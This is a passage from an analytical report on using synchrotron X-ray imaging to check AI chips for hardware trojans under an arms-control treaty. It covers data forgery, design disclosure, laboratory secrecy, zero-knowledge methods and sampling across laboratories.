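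The alarm threshold was 2 in the test with altered software that acted only at certain times of day. A second test used software that compared the total count with the expected total, then added or dropped counts to make up the difference. The team raised the threshold to 4 for this test, probably because the detector's response had drifted more between runs, and 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded it. One comparison on the untouched system also gave an unusually high value, perhaps because the detector had just started up. An inspector who took that value as proof of tampering would have made a false accusation.

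Both alterations were in a common software library that the measuring program loads when it runs, so a check of the program's own source code would have missed them. Replaying the settings tests the hardware, the libraries and the program together. Vavrek and colleagues suggest that the inspector also run the second sequence before the real measurement, if the treaty allows it, in case the tampering software deletes itself after falsifying the result.

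On a beamline, an inspector could vary the exposure time, the X-ray energy and the distance to the detector, though this is an inference and nobody seems to have tried it. A synchrotron's beam changes from day to day, so drift would probably be a bigger problem than it was with a small radioactive source. The inspector might have to loosen the threshold, and smaller alterations would then go undetected.

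### What overlapping patterns reveal

Someone could also alter the data after they leave the detector. Ptychography offers some protection here, because neighbouring patterns record the same wiring. Suppose the beam is a disc of diameter *D* and moves a distance *s* between spots, so that the overlap is *o* = 1 − *s*/*D*. There is one spot for every area *s*², and each covers an area of π*D*²/4, so the average number of spots covering any point on the chip is

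$$n = \frac{\pi}{4(1-o)^2}$$

This gives about 3.3 spots per point at 51 percent overlap and 20 at 80 percent. *Object Initialization For Ptychographic Scans With Reduced Overlap* (2022) tests the effect of having fewer spots by discarding some from a real Swiss Light Source scan with 51 percent overlap. Discarding half the spots reduced the overlap to 31 percent, or about 1.6 spots per point, and caused only a few errors in the image. With only a quarter of the spots left, many patterns barely overlapped and the image was badly degraded. *Blind Ptychography* (2018) finds on theoretical grounds that about 50 percent is the least overlap that gives a unique answer when the beam is also unknown.

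Suppose an owner wants to delete one suspicious wire from the raw data. At 51 percent overlap, the wire contributes to about three patterns at each angle, so it would affect more than 3,000 patterns in a scan with 1,000 angles (an illustrative number). If the owner changes only some of them, the rest will still match a chip with the wire, and no single object will fit them all. The owner also can't remove the wire by retouching one part of a pattern, because the wire affects speckles across the whole detector.

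But the inspector would need to allow some mismatch, because real data never fit perfectly. Muriithi, Tanner and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimisation for Scalable Ptychographic Image Reconstruction*, attribute this to noise, flaws in the experiment and simplifications in the model. They ran four reconstruction algorithms on the same scan of a butterfly wing scale. All four recovered its structure, but their final mismatch scores ranged from about 14 to 68, partly because the algorithms minimise different quantities. A fixed limit on the total mismatch would therefore be a poor test for tampering. Looking for diffraction patterns that fit much worse than their neighbours might work better, but noise could still hide a small enough edit.

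Consistent data can also be produced without a chip. To test their software, Muriithi and colleagues computed complete data sets of up to 1.02 million patterns, with realistic photon noise and variations in the beam, using two stock photographs as the simulated object. *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025) combined invented objects with beams reconstructed from real experiments. *Advantage of Machine Learning over Maximum Likelihood in Limited-Angle Low-Photon X-Ray Tomography* (2021) generated random circuit layouts and simulated X-ray images of them.

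These simulations are ordinary research, but they show that consistent data need not have come from a real chip. The reference design describes a clean chip, and a complete data set computed from it would be entirely self-consistent. The inspector might notice that the patterns fitted too well or that the copper edges were too smooth, but relying on this would be unwise because a state with its own synchrotron knows what real imperfections look like.

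### Tying the data to the chip on the stage

The inspector therefore needs evidence that the data came from the chip in the beam at the time of the scan. It could choose the scan positions at random at the last moment, have the instrument commit to the data as it records them, or add a reference object of its own. No one seems to have published a proposal to do any of these for chip inspections, so what follows is inference.

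Random positions would make a data set prepared in advance useless, because it would be for the wrong spots. They should not harm the image. Muriithi and colleagues shifted their simulated positions at random because, they note, a perfectly regular grid causes flaws in the reconstruction. The inspector might also be able to confirm the positions from the patterns. *Scanning diffraction imaging without stable illumination and scan position information* (2023) used software to recover the positions to within a pixel at only 10 percent overlap, in simulations of a variant of ptychography.

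However, a computer can simulate patterns faster than a microscope records them. Muriithi and colleagues' software reconstructed an image from 200,000 patterns in under three minutes on one graphics processor, by repeatedly calculating what the patterns should look like. A chip scan involves more data, but it also leaves more time for computing, since the fine laminography scan published in 2019 took 60 hours. Random positions would stop an owner from reusing old data, but not from simulating new data during the scan.

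The instrument could commit to its data with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find another file that gives the same one. The recorder could calculate a hash for each pattern as it arrives and send it to both states immediately. If each hash also depends on the one before, the record forms a chain:

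$$h_j = H(h_{j-1},\, I_j,\, \mathbf{r}_j)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *I*<sub>j</sub> the pattern and **r**<sub>j</sub> its position. After that, neither state could alter, drop or reorder a pattern without the other being able to tell. For example, if the scan took place in the inspector's country and the inspector alleged a trojan, the owner could demand the data that matched the hashes. But the recorder would also hash simulated patterns, so the chain would only show that nobody had changed the data after it was hashed.

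A reference object would make live simulation harder. Suppose the inspector brings a small object that the owner has never seen, and the beam covers part of it and part of the chip at once. The detector records

$$|A+B|^2 = |A|^2 + |B|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Re}(AB^*)$$

where *A* is the wave from the chip and *B* the wave from the reference object. The last term comes from interference between the two. Someone who knew only the clean chip could not calculate it, and adding a separate pattern of the reference object would leave it out.

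If the reference object sat beside the chip, the beam would cover both only near the edge. A thin film of randomly scattered metal particles over the whole region might work better, since laminography could separate the film from the wiring by depth. The particles would have to show up clearly in X-rays, but Esch and colleagues could not see the flakes of a tamper-indicating glitter paint with their portable equipment.

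An owner could still work out the film's pattern from the early part of the scan and simulate the rest. But by then both states would hold hashes of the patterns recorded early in the scan. Those patterns would show the real chip, including any trojan, and the simulated ones would contradict them. The inspector would need to examine the early patterns separately, because a few among millions could easily be mistaken for noise. To avoid the contradiction, the owner would have to alter patterns between the sensor and the recorder before knowing the film's pattern, which looks very difficult. Putting a clean chip on the stage before the inspector applied the film would be much easier, so these measures depend on the chain of custody.

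### Forged images

Editing a finished image is easier than forging raw data. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to edit hospital CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images of the body, by adding or removing lung tumours. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then examined 100 scans, 70 of which were forgeries.

The radiologists read the first 80 scans without knowing that any were forged, and the attack succeeded for about 99 percent of the added tumours and 96 percent of the removed ones. The team then told them about the forgeries and gave them the other 20 scans. They still misjudged 60 to 70 percent of the added tumours and about 90 percent of the removed ones (the paper's introduction and results section give slightly different figures). Removing a tumour is the equivalent of a false pass, and after the warning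 it was the harder forgery to notice. The team also tried the cruder method of pasting real tumours into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

The team showed that such an attack was practical by secretly intercepting and altering scans in a working hospital's network, where the data travelled unencrypted. They thought the best way to detect forgeries was to have the scanner digitally sign each scan. The standard file format already allowed signatures, but they had never seen a hospital system use them.

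Forgery has become easier since then. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors can now alter genuine medical scans convincingly from a written instruction, and presents about 90,000 images covering 19 kinds of disease. The evidence on whether experts can recognise wholly synthetic images is mixed. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), radiologists who gave an answer picked out the synthetic X-ray only 50.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But in *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74 percent of synthetic X-rays, and reached 96.7 percent accuracy overall when they voted as a group. How well experts do probably depends heavily on which software made the images.

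Automatic detectors have improved too. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on CT scans forged by one method and tested it on scans forged by others. Given one forged and one genuine scan, it would rate the forged one more suspicious about 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the best earlier detector. This is good progress, but it would not settle a dispute between governments. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest images and an inspector needed 25 separate scans to cover a security module, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. Pontorno and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested their detector on other parts of the body, let alone on chips.

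A chip differs from a patient in ways that help both the forger and the inspector. Mirsky and colleagues' software had to generate healthy tissue because no blueprint exists for a particular person's lungs, whereas an owner hiding a trojan could copy the correct wiring from the chip's reference design. But the inspector can ask for the raw data and recompute the image, which would expose an edit made only to the image. If the raw data are also in doubt, the inspector can ask for another scan, as long as the first one did not destroy the wiring.

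### Honest faults that look like tampering

Even a genuine image can lead to a false accusation if the inspector mistakes a manufacturing fault for a trojan. Walker (2022), in *Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis*, encountered this problem at Sandia with a 16-layer, 11-by-16-inch circuit board. Walker compared X-ray images of each layer with images of a trusted copy and with the design files. Walker found a broken connection, metal rings around drilled holes with less than the required width of 25 micrometres, and a layer misaligned by about half a degree.

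Walker attributed the faults to poor workmanship, but noted that one could easily read them as signs of counterfeiting. Boards with components attached were harder to judge, because dense metals absorbed and scattered the X-rays and left ghostly marks in the images. Analysts also had to line up the images with the design files by hand. A chip has far more features than a circuit board, so there would be many more small departures from the design to dispute.

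Automating the comparison would leave less room for argument but could make a false pass more likely. An earlier Sandia project, described in *Cooperative Verification Using Radiography Behind an Information Barrier* (Little, Weber and Wilson, 2015), used software to reduce an X-ray image to a list of distinctive features and compare it with a list from a trusted item. In tests on simulated X-ray images of an electronic timer about ten centimetres long, the software still matched the images after a slight change in angle, added noise or blurring.

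That tolerance is useful for confirming that a box contains the right kind of timer, but it would be a serious weakness in finding a trojan, since a few extra transistors would change the image much less than the blurring did. The sensitivity tests varied only the imaging conditions, so they did not measure the smallest change to the timer that the software could detect.

Brotz suggests a way to measure this for design checks in general. Engineers would run a comparison method on many designs, some faithful to the original and some deliberately altered, and count how often it accepted the faithful ones and caught the altered ones. He recommends that one organisation prepare the designs and another test them blind. For chip images, the two states could use such a trial to agree on a tolerance before the first inspection, when neither would know which of them a looser tolerance would favour.

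## What the images reveal about a proprietary chip design

Someone has to look closely at the chip's wiring to set that tolerance and later to apply it. The owner may object, because an image detailed enough to rule out a hidden circuit is also detailed enough to copy much of the design. Levi and Aeppli present both exposing hidden circuits and revealing the design as strengths of laminography, writing that "no trade secret or hardware trojan can hide" from it. In USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019), Levi says that "hiding intellectual property in a chip is over".

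### What a scan shows and what it leaves out

An analyst with a sharp enough image can trace the connections between transistors and recover the netlist, as technicians do after delayering. The image also contains clues about the foundry, the factory that made the chip. The Swiss and American team scanned small cylinders cut from several companies' chips, and Levi and Aeppli report that the details were as distinctive as fingerprints and revealed much about the manufacturing processes. The technology news site HEXUS quoted Levi as saying that a scan can identify both the foundry and the designer. A state whose chips contain no trojan might still refuse a scan if export controls had barred the foundry from supplying them.

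A scan may not let a rival make the chip. An image shows the finished structure but not the temperatures, chemicals and sequence of steps that a foundry needs to produce it reliably. Levi and Aeppli wrote in 2022 that they would need further improvements to identify all of a chip's materials. The images would therefore be most useful to a rival that already had a factory capable of making the chip, though any rival could learn from how the designers had arranged the memory and arithmetic units. Levi did suggest in 2024, according to USC Viterbi, that laboratories might one day reverse-engineer and manufacture chips "as a service".

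A scan might also expose data stored in the hardware. Some chips hold a secret cryptographic key in fuses that the manufacturer burns. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article from a blockchain research company, warns that blown fuses are relatively large features and hard to protect from someone with physical access. The owner could avoid exposing keys by handing over chips before anyone writes keys into them. It is harder to keep the software that starts the chip out of the scan, because manufacturers often store it permanently in the chip's memory, and Baker and colleagues think the inspector may need to scan that memory for malicious code.

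### The foundry's secrets

A chip design passes through several stages, and different companies own the secrets at each one. Engineers first write code that describes what the chip should do. Software converts the code into a netlist and then into a layout file, which Flashbots describes as a giant image that the foundry prints layer by layer. The last conversion requires the foundry's process design kit, which includes the standard building blocks for its manufacturing process.

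Foundries usually keep their process design kits secret because a kit can reveal how the manufacturing process works. Their confidentiality agreements also cover any layout file made with the kit, so a company that designs a chip may not be free to publish its own layout. It may also have licensed parts of the design, such as the memory controller, from other firms that forbid publication.

The state that owns a chip might therefore need permission from companies it does not control. Many leading chips come from TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Flashbots points out that a foundry unwilling to publish its layout files would probably also object to images that provably resemble them, and could deny a design team access to its best processes. The US or Chinese government could order a domestic company to cooperate, but would have to bargain with a foreign one.

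The reference design may be more sensitive than the X-ray scan. The scan contains noise and small errors and an analyst has to interpret it, while the design's layout file is clean and complete. The inspector can't check the chip without some form of access to that file.

### A published verification chip and a leading accelerator

Disclosure would do little harm if the inspected chip had a published design. A small verification chip could have a published design from the start. Flashbots lists several projects, including OpenTitan, that already publish much of their design but keep the layout file closed to use a modern foundry process.

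Publishing the layout too would mean using an older process. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced process with an open design kit was at 130 nanometres, while the best commercial processes were at around 2 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can change the cost by a factor of 20 and the power and speed by a factor of five to ten. This might be acceptable for a chip that only records readings. Its wiring would also be much coarser, so the inspector could scan it faster. But larger features also make it easier for whoever holds the chip to probe it for secrets.

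A leading accelerator is harder to open to inspection because its design has great commercial and military value. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification may require significant disclosures, but argue that these may matter less than they first appear to. They note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips. Companies might also benefit, because outside scrutiny would give customers more confidence in their products.

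The argument from theft is only partly convincing. A stolen design helps the thief until the next generation makes it out of date. A stronger reason to think a scan would disclose little, though this is an inference, is that a state with a synchrotron could already scan any accelerator it could buy or smuggle. Levi and Aeppli bought their first Intel processor in a shop. Scanning is also becoming easier. The Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* describes a new X-ray microscope at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that is more than ten times as efficient and suits chips. The owner of an accelerator on general sale should therefore worry mainly about the layout file. The images would matter more for a chip that a state designed for its own use and never sold.

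### How a shared laboratory leaks

Even if the chip's owner accepts that the inspector will see the images, it may not want anyone else to see them. Most synchrotrons exist for open science. Their staff help mount samples and process data, scientists from many countries visit, and some laboratories let users run experiments over the internet. The laboratory usually keeps the data on its computers, and its rules may require it to publish them.

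Users of the Swiss Light Source must accept the data policy of the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) before they get access. Only the experimental team can see the data for the first three years after the experiment. Data from public research then become open to everyone. According to its full text, the policy covers publicly funded research unless the research is exempt or another agreement applies. Governments would be paying for an inspection, so the two states would be wise to get an exemption in writing.

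The exemption would have to cover data storage and experiment listings as well as publication. PSI's *Data Catalog and Archive* describes long-term storage on tape at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, across the Alps from the synchrotron. PSI also publishes a list of recently finished experiments, which anyone can filter by beamline. An entry might reveal that an inspection had taken place even if the images stayed secret.

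Other laboratories let customers pay to keep their data private. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, excludes proprietary research from its open-data policy. Its *Scientific Data Policy* defines proprietary research as work done through purchased commercial access.

*A Dedicated Synchrotron Beamline Suite for Enhanced Validation of Integrated Circuits* (Principe, 2019) describes two ways to get access to NSLS-II, the synchrotron at Brookhaven in the United States. Academics submit proposals, typically wait six months and get about a week of access. Companies can sign a research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose staff ran three beamlines there at the time. Intel has used another open facility, the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, to find failures in its chip packages, according to that facility. Packages are much less sensitive than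 the circuitry inside them, but Intel's work there shows that a chip company will take unreleased results to a shared laboratory.

These arrangements protect a company from its competitors and the public, but not from the laboratory, whose staff may still handle the sample and the files. That is acceptable to Intel at a laboratory in Berkeley, but the Chinese owner of a chip being imaged at an American synchrotron would regard the staff as the main risk. Certification would therefore have to cover the building's networks, archive and staff as well as the equipment.

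### The DARPA nanoscope

The US government has already had to weigh open access against secrecy for a chip-imaging microscope. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted to check the chips in American weapons for malicious circuits when it trusted neither the designer nor the factory. It had earlier sponsored X-ray imaging of circuits at Stanford's synchrotron, SSRL, according to a 2011 SSRL report, and then bought a customised microscope that would attach to a synchrotron.

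Martz, Kallman and colleagues (2013), in *X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance*, describe the instrument. It magnified the image with X-ray optics instead of using ptychography, and could resolve details of 50 nanometres. Scanning one small block of a chip would take about three minutes, but a chip contains a very large number of blocks. At the speed of the Stanford prototype, they calculated that scanning a chip two centimetres on a side would take

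$$T = 3.5\ \text{s} \times 100 \times \frac{(2\ \text{cm})^2}{(27\ \mu\text{m})^2} \approx 6\ \text{years}$$

Each X-ray view takes 3.5 seconds, and each block needs 100 views and is 27 micrometres wide after allowing for overlap. The researchers hoped to reduce the scan time to four months with a faster instrument and only ten views per block. At that rate, a region half a centimetre on a side would take eight days.

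When the programme's funding ended, several institutions offered to house the microscope. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, knew the security work best. But it had no X-ray source, would have needed at least two years to get the microscope running, and planned to give outsiders only limited access. Most of the national laboratories would have put the microscope in a restricted area.

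In April 2013 DARPA chose Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which proposed to install the instrument at the Advanced Light Source. Livermore already ran three similar instruments and offered unclassified access "in a university environment". The programme manager, Kerry Bernstein, acknowledged that Livermore would have to develop procedures that kept adversaries from learning what it was examining while accommodating the university culture. DARPA therefore accepted a security problem in return for wider use and an earlier start.

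The microscope reached Livermore that summer. In August, Martz and colleagues were still looking for a group of users to pay for upgrading an unused beamline, and thought they could have the instrument working within a year of getting the money. There appears to be no public record that they got it working. An equipment list from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory includes a laboratory microscope from the same maker and access to a beamline at Berkeley, but it does not show what happened to DARPA's instrument.

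IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, later funded four groups to image chips under a programme called RAVEN, according to ISI's *Novel X-ray Technique Maps Microchip in 3D*. Principe, who founded a company that makes synchrotron instruments, proposed a set of chip-checking beamlines at Brookhaven for several government agencies. According to the column in EDFA magazine, mechanisms already exist for placing them in a secure facility inside the synchrotron building. For comparison, NIST's three beamlines cost about $50 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain, not counting specialised equipment for chips.

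Such a secure area would keep out visiting scientists and could have its own computers and storage. It would suit an American agency checking American weapons. In an inspection between rivals, however, foreign inspectors would have to come inside, so it would help only against leaks to everyone else.

### Scanning less of the chip

The inspector could see less if it scanned only the part of the chip that matters for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest this for a known security module, mainly to save time, but it would also keep most of an accelerator's circuitry out of the images. They note, however, that the module could be a decoy. The inspector has to confirm that it works as part of the rest of the chip, which would mean following its connections into circuitry the owner wants to hide. The owner could make this check easier by designing the module with few connections or by putting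 it on a separate chip.

Coarser images of the remaining circuitry might also help. Flashbots describes an idea from Huang for chips whose netlist is public but whose layout is not. Engineers would use the netlist to calculate the maximum number of transistors each region should contain, and any region that looked denser would be suspicious. A trojan that waits for a particular signal can't be arbitrarily small. Flashbots estimates that recognising one 64-bit number takes more than 400 transistors.

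Flashbots proposes using infrared images, but a coarse X-ray survey could serve the same purpose. However, nobody has yet developed methods for calculating reliable limits, and the designer of a leading accelerator would probably not want to publish the netlist either. The idea is better suited to a verification chip from a foundry that insists on keeping the chip's layout secret.

### Releasing only a match or a mismatch

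An information barrier could in principle allow a full scan without showing anyone the images. A computer in a sealed room would reconstruct the chip, compare it with the reference design, and light a green lamp for a match or a red one for a mismatch. Each comparison would disclose at most one bit of information. The chip's owner should still limit the number of comparisons, because an inspector who could test many reference designs might gradually work out the real one.

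Both sides also have to trust the barrier. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues discuss this problem for nuclear inspections in a paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) workshop. A hardware trojan in the barrier could produce a false green light or leak secrets. If it acted only during the inspection, it could escape notice, because the inspector usually cannot examine the barrier afterwards.

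This problem is especially awkward when the inspected item is a chip, because the states would need trustworthy chips to check whether chips are trustworthy. Baker and colleagues make the same point about confidential computing in general, which protects secrets only on hardware that the inspector has other reasons to trust. The states could build the barrier from simple, published chips and scan those openly first, but such chips might be too slow to reconstruct a large three-dimensional image.

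A red light would also be difficult to handle, because it could mean either a trojan or a harmless fault. The owner would have to show the suspicious area or leave the accusation unanswered. As a compromise, the two sides could agree beforehand that a red light releases only the image of a small patch around the mismatch.

Flashbots considers letting people do the comparison. The foundry would give a few verifiers its layout file and design kit, and they would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the published netlist and that the image matches the layout. One honest verifier could expose a false statement, but the foundry would choose the verifiers, which limits how far anyone else should trust them. Rival states could each insist on having their own verifier, but the inspecting state's verifier would then see the foundry's secret files.

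A cryptographic proof could replace the committee. Flashbots suggests a SNARK, a short proof that a calculation gave a particular result, without revealing the data used. These proofs take far more computing than the calculation itself, but the foundry would need only a few, since the images they covered could then serve as references for other chips. The proof would cover only the calculation, so it could not show that the image came from the chip on the stage.

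### Zero-knowledge checks on warheads

Physicists have looked for ways to compare secret objects without recording the secret, a need that arose in nuclear disarmament. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission tested whether it could show outsiders that warheads had been destroyed, and found that even the least intrusive inspection would reveal many items of classified design information, according to FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*.

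The paper by Philippe, Glaser and colleagues explains the alternative with cups of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles, *X*, without telling him the number. She puts 100 − *X* marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both, whatever *X* is, so he learns nothing about it. If the cups differ, she has at most an even chance of having prepared each bucket for the cup Bob empties into it. Over five rounds, Bob has about a 97 percent chance of catching her.

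For warheads, an X-ray-like image made with neutrons replaces the marbles. Suppose that detector *i* would count *N*<sub>i</sub> neutrons behind a genuine warhead. The owner secretly exposes that detector in advance, so that it already holds *N*<sub>max</sub> − *N*<sub>i</sub> counts. If the inspected item would add *M*<sub>i</sub> counts, the expected total is

$$N_{\max} - N_i + M_i$$

For a genuine warhead, *M*<sub>i</sub> equals *N*<sub>i</sub>, so every detector ends up near *N*<sub>max</sub> and the image is blank. The random scatter in the counts depends only on *N*<sub>max</sub>, so it reveals nothing either. The owner prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set to use with the inspected item and which with a reference warhead. An owner who prepared a set to suit a fake warhead could not be sure the inspector would use that set with the fake.

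The detectors can be small vials of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles. They have no electronics to tamper with, and the inspector can examine them afterwards. In simulations with 367 detectors, reported in the INMM proceedings, 1,000 counts were enough to reveal large changes. A 95 percent chance of detecting that 7 percent of an eight-kilogram tungsten object had been replaced with lead required up to 32,000 counts. The scatter is about the square root of the count, so the higher count reduced it from roughly 3 percent of the count to 0.6 percent.

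A later experiment used only seven detectors, with small blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. Three of the four altered arrangements were obvious. The fourth, in which aluminium replaced a single steel block, gave a result that a genuine item would produce by chance about once in 77 tests.

Newer designs avoid preparing the detectors in advance. In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, Goldston, Gläser and colleagues propose combining the neutron image with a printed complement in real time. They also describe viewing two objects through opposite sides of a rotating patterned mask, so that identical objects produce a steady signal. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) built a neutron imager with a mask of this general type. The imager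 raises an alarm when the count falls outside set limits. After twenty laboratory trials, they judged the alarm rates high enough to encourage a state to comply with a treaty.

No one appears to have published an attempt to do this with chips, and several difficulties are likely. Two warheads of the same type are nearly identical at the scale of these measurements, but two honest chips differ in copper roughness and layer alignment, and ptychography is sensitive to both. The leftover pattern would not be blank, so it might cause a false alarm and could also reveal part of the design. The warhead scheme has the same problem if the owner makes a mistake, and the INMM paper suggests adding a safeguard. A trojan would also make up far less than 7 percent of a chip, and ptychography uses electronic detectors.

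The scheme also depends on a reference item that the inspector believes is genuine. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, raised this problem with American and Chinese arms control specialists in Beijing, and also asked how an inspector would know that a relevant measurement had taken place. For warheads, the inspector might pick the reference from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A deployed chip would not be as safe a choice, because an owner who designed a trojan could put it in every copy, and the inspector would then learn only that the chips matched. To get a reference it could trust, the inspector would have to examine at least one chip and its design in full, which would disclose the secrets that the method was supposed to protect.

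## Imaging the chips at more than one facility

In the simplest arrangement, each state would image the other's chips at its own synchrotron, with Argonne scanning Chinese chips and Huairou scanning American ones. Nobody appears to have published such a plan for chips, so any assessment of its merits rests on inference and arithmetic.

Imaging chips in its own country solves most of the authentication problem for the inspector, because its own engineers choose and install the detector and maintain the software, and the chips' owner never has private access to either. The inspector still has to guard against disloyal staff and foreign parts, as any national laboratory does. It also needs a sound chain of custody to know that the right chip has arrived.

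The chip's owner benefits much less from the arrangement. A scan of a Chinese chip at Argonne could still lead to a leaked design or a false accusation, and China could offer other governments only its own denial.

Both laboratories could therefore image the chips. This discloses nothing extra, because the second laboratory belongs to the state that owns the design, and it gives that state its own image to use in answering an accusation. Outsiders would learn most when a laboratory reported a result unwelcome to its own government. If Huairou confirmed an American alarm about a Chinese chip, Beijing would find the result very hard to dispute, whereas a clean result from Huairou would persuade few people in Washington.

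### Scanning one chip twice or two chips once

The two laboratories cannot divide a chip into identical samples, as they could a liquid, because each part of the chip contains different circuitry. They must either scan the same chip in turn or scan different chips from one batch.

| Result | Same chip at both laboratories | One chip from the batch at each |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a match | The images of that chip are probably right | Both chips probably match the design |
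| Both find the same mismatch | The feature is almost certainly in the chip | The feature is probably in much of the batch |
| Only one finds a mismatch | One image is wrong, or the chip changed between scans | One image is wrong, or the chips really differ |

Two images of the same chip should agree even in the roughness of the copper, so the laboratories can compare them directly without the reference design. If the images differ, somebody has made a mistake, forged something, swapped the chip or damaged it. But the comparison reveals very little about the rest of the batch. Scanning a different chip at each laboratory covers more of the batch, but a disagreement is harder to interpret because both laboratories may be right.

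The laboratories could resolve many such disagreements by exchanging chips and scanning again. Suppose Argonne finds an extra circuit in its chip and Huairou finds none in its own. If Huairou then finds the circuit in Argonne's chip, the chips differ. If Argonne instead finds the circuit in both chips and Huairou finds it in neither, at least one laboratory is at fault.

This exchange is possible only if the chips survive the first scan, as they do with X-rays but not with delayering. Flashbots points out that photographs of a delayered chip are hard to tie to that particular chip, so a laboratory could frame the manufacturer. Even with X-rays, the second laboratory receives a chip that technicians have already removed from its package and thinned. It would be sensible for engineers from both states to prepare the chip together and record its fingerprint before either laboratory scans it.

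### How many chips to scan

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch and the inspector scans *n* chips at random. The chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the inspector needs to sample 299 chips for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. Scanning a module 0.2 millimetres square on each of them would take about 51 years of continuous beam time at the 2019 laminography rate, or about 15 months with the hoped-for fortyfold increase in speed.

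This assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it scans. If it recognises only a fraction *d* of them, the chance of catching at least one falls to

$$P = 1-(1-fd)^n$$

With *d* at 80 percent, scanning the same 299 chips gives a 91 percent chance, and the inspector needs to scan 373 to get back to 95 percent. With *d* at 50 percent, the inspector needs 598. Two laboratories could share the work if both states trusted both sets of results. If each state trusts only its own laboratory, each laboratory has to scan the full number.

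The inspector may need far fewer scans, depending on how the trojan got into the chips. A factory prints each layer of circuitry through a patterned mask and normally uses the same masks for a whole production run. A trojan in the design or the masks would therefore be in every chip, and a thorough scan of one chip could find it. To alter only some of the chips, an adversary would have to make a second set of masks and mix the chips made from each set, or edit finished chips one at a time, and a state could afford to do either.

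Sampling works badly against a state that alters only the few chips it needs. If ten chips in a batch of 100,000 contain a trojan, the inspector must scan about 26,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. (The formula gives about 30,000 because it ignores how much of the batch such a large sample uses up.) A coarse check of every chip, such as Huang's infrared photographs, might work better here. The inspector could also assign chips to machines at random, so that the owner could not place the altered ones where they mattered.

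### Why two laboratories can make the same mistake

Suppose each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of missing a particular trojan. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. But some causes of failure would affect both laboratories at once. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures and often model them by assuming that a fraction *β* of each laboratory's failures is shared. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

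$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

If a fifth of the failures are shared, this gives 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6 percent. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *β* for synchrotrons. A third laboratory would lower the figure only to about 2.1 percent, and adding more could never bring it below 2 percent. Halving the shared fraction would lower it to 1.8 percent with two laboratories. The states would therefore gain more by making their two laboratories less alike than by adding a third of the same kind.

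Detectors are an obvious cause of shared failures. If both laboratories bought their detectors from the same company, the detectors would share any flaw or trojan in the readout chips. Both laboratories might also use the same reconstruction software. Their scientists may have trained in the same research groups and learned to dismiss the same odd marks as noise. Rivals have little reason to collude, so Argonne and Huairou are a better pair than two laboratories in allied countries, but they can still share a supplier without noticing.

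Two laboratories would share some failures no matter how different they and their equipment were. Both would miss a backdoor in the reference design or a trojan that changed only a transistor's doping.

### How chemical inspectors use several laboratories

When inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send samples away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two approved laboratories to examine them. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a full rehearsal.

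A laboratory in Singapore prepared a liquid, and the OPCW's team leader split it into vials, sealed them and sent them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there prepared two other kinds of vial that looked the same, controls containing a known chemical and blanks containing none. Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States each received one vial of each of the three kinds, and two spare vials of the original liquid stayed in a secure archive.

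All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank. They also agreed on the main chemical in the real sample, but one laboratory found an additional banned or restricted chemical after concentrating the sample heavily. The other two had not necessarily made a mistake, because the OPCW did not require them to report chemicals below a set level. Two synchrotrons could disagree for the same reason if one had sharper resolution, so the states should agree beforehand on the smallest feature the laboratories have to report.

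Rival states take part in this system. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, China and Russia and one in Iran. Four of the 29 were suspended, which meant they received no real samples. A laboratory normally has to take a test every year, and its last three grades must be three A's or two A's and a B.

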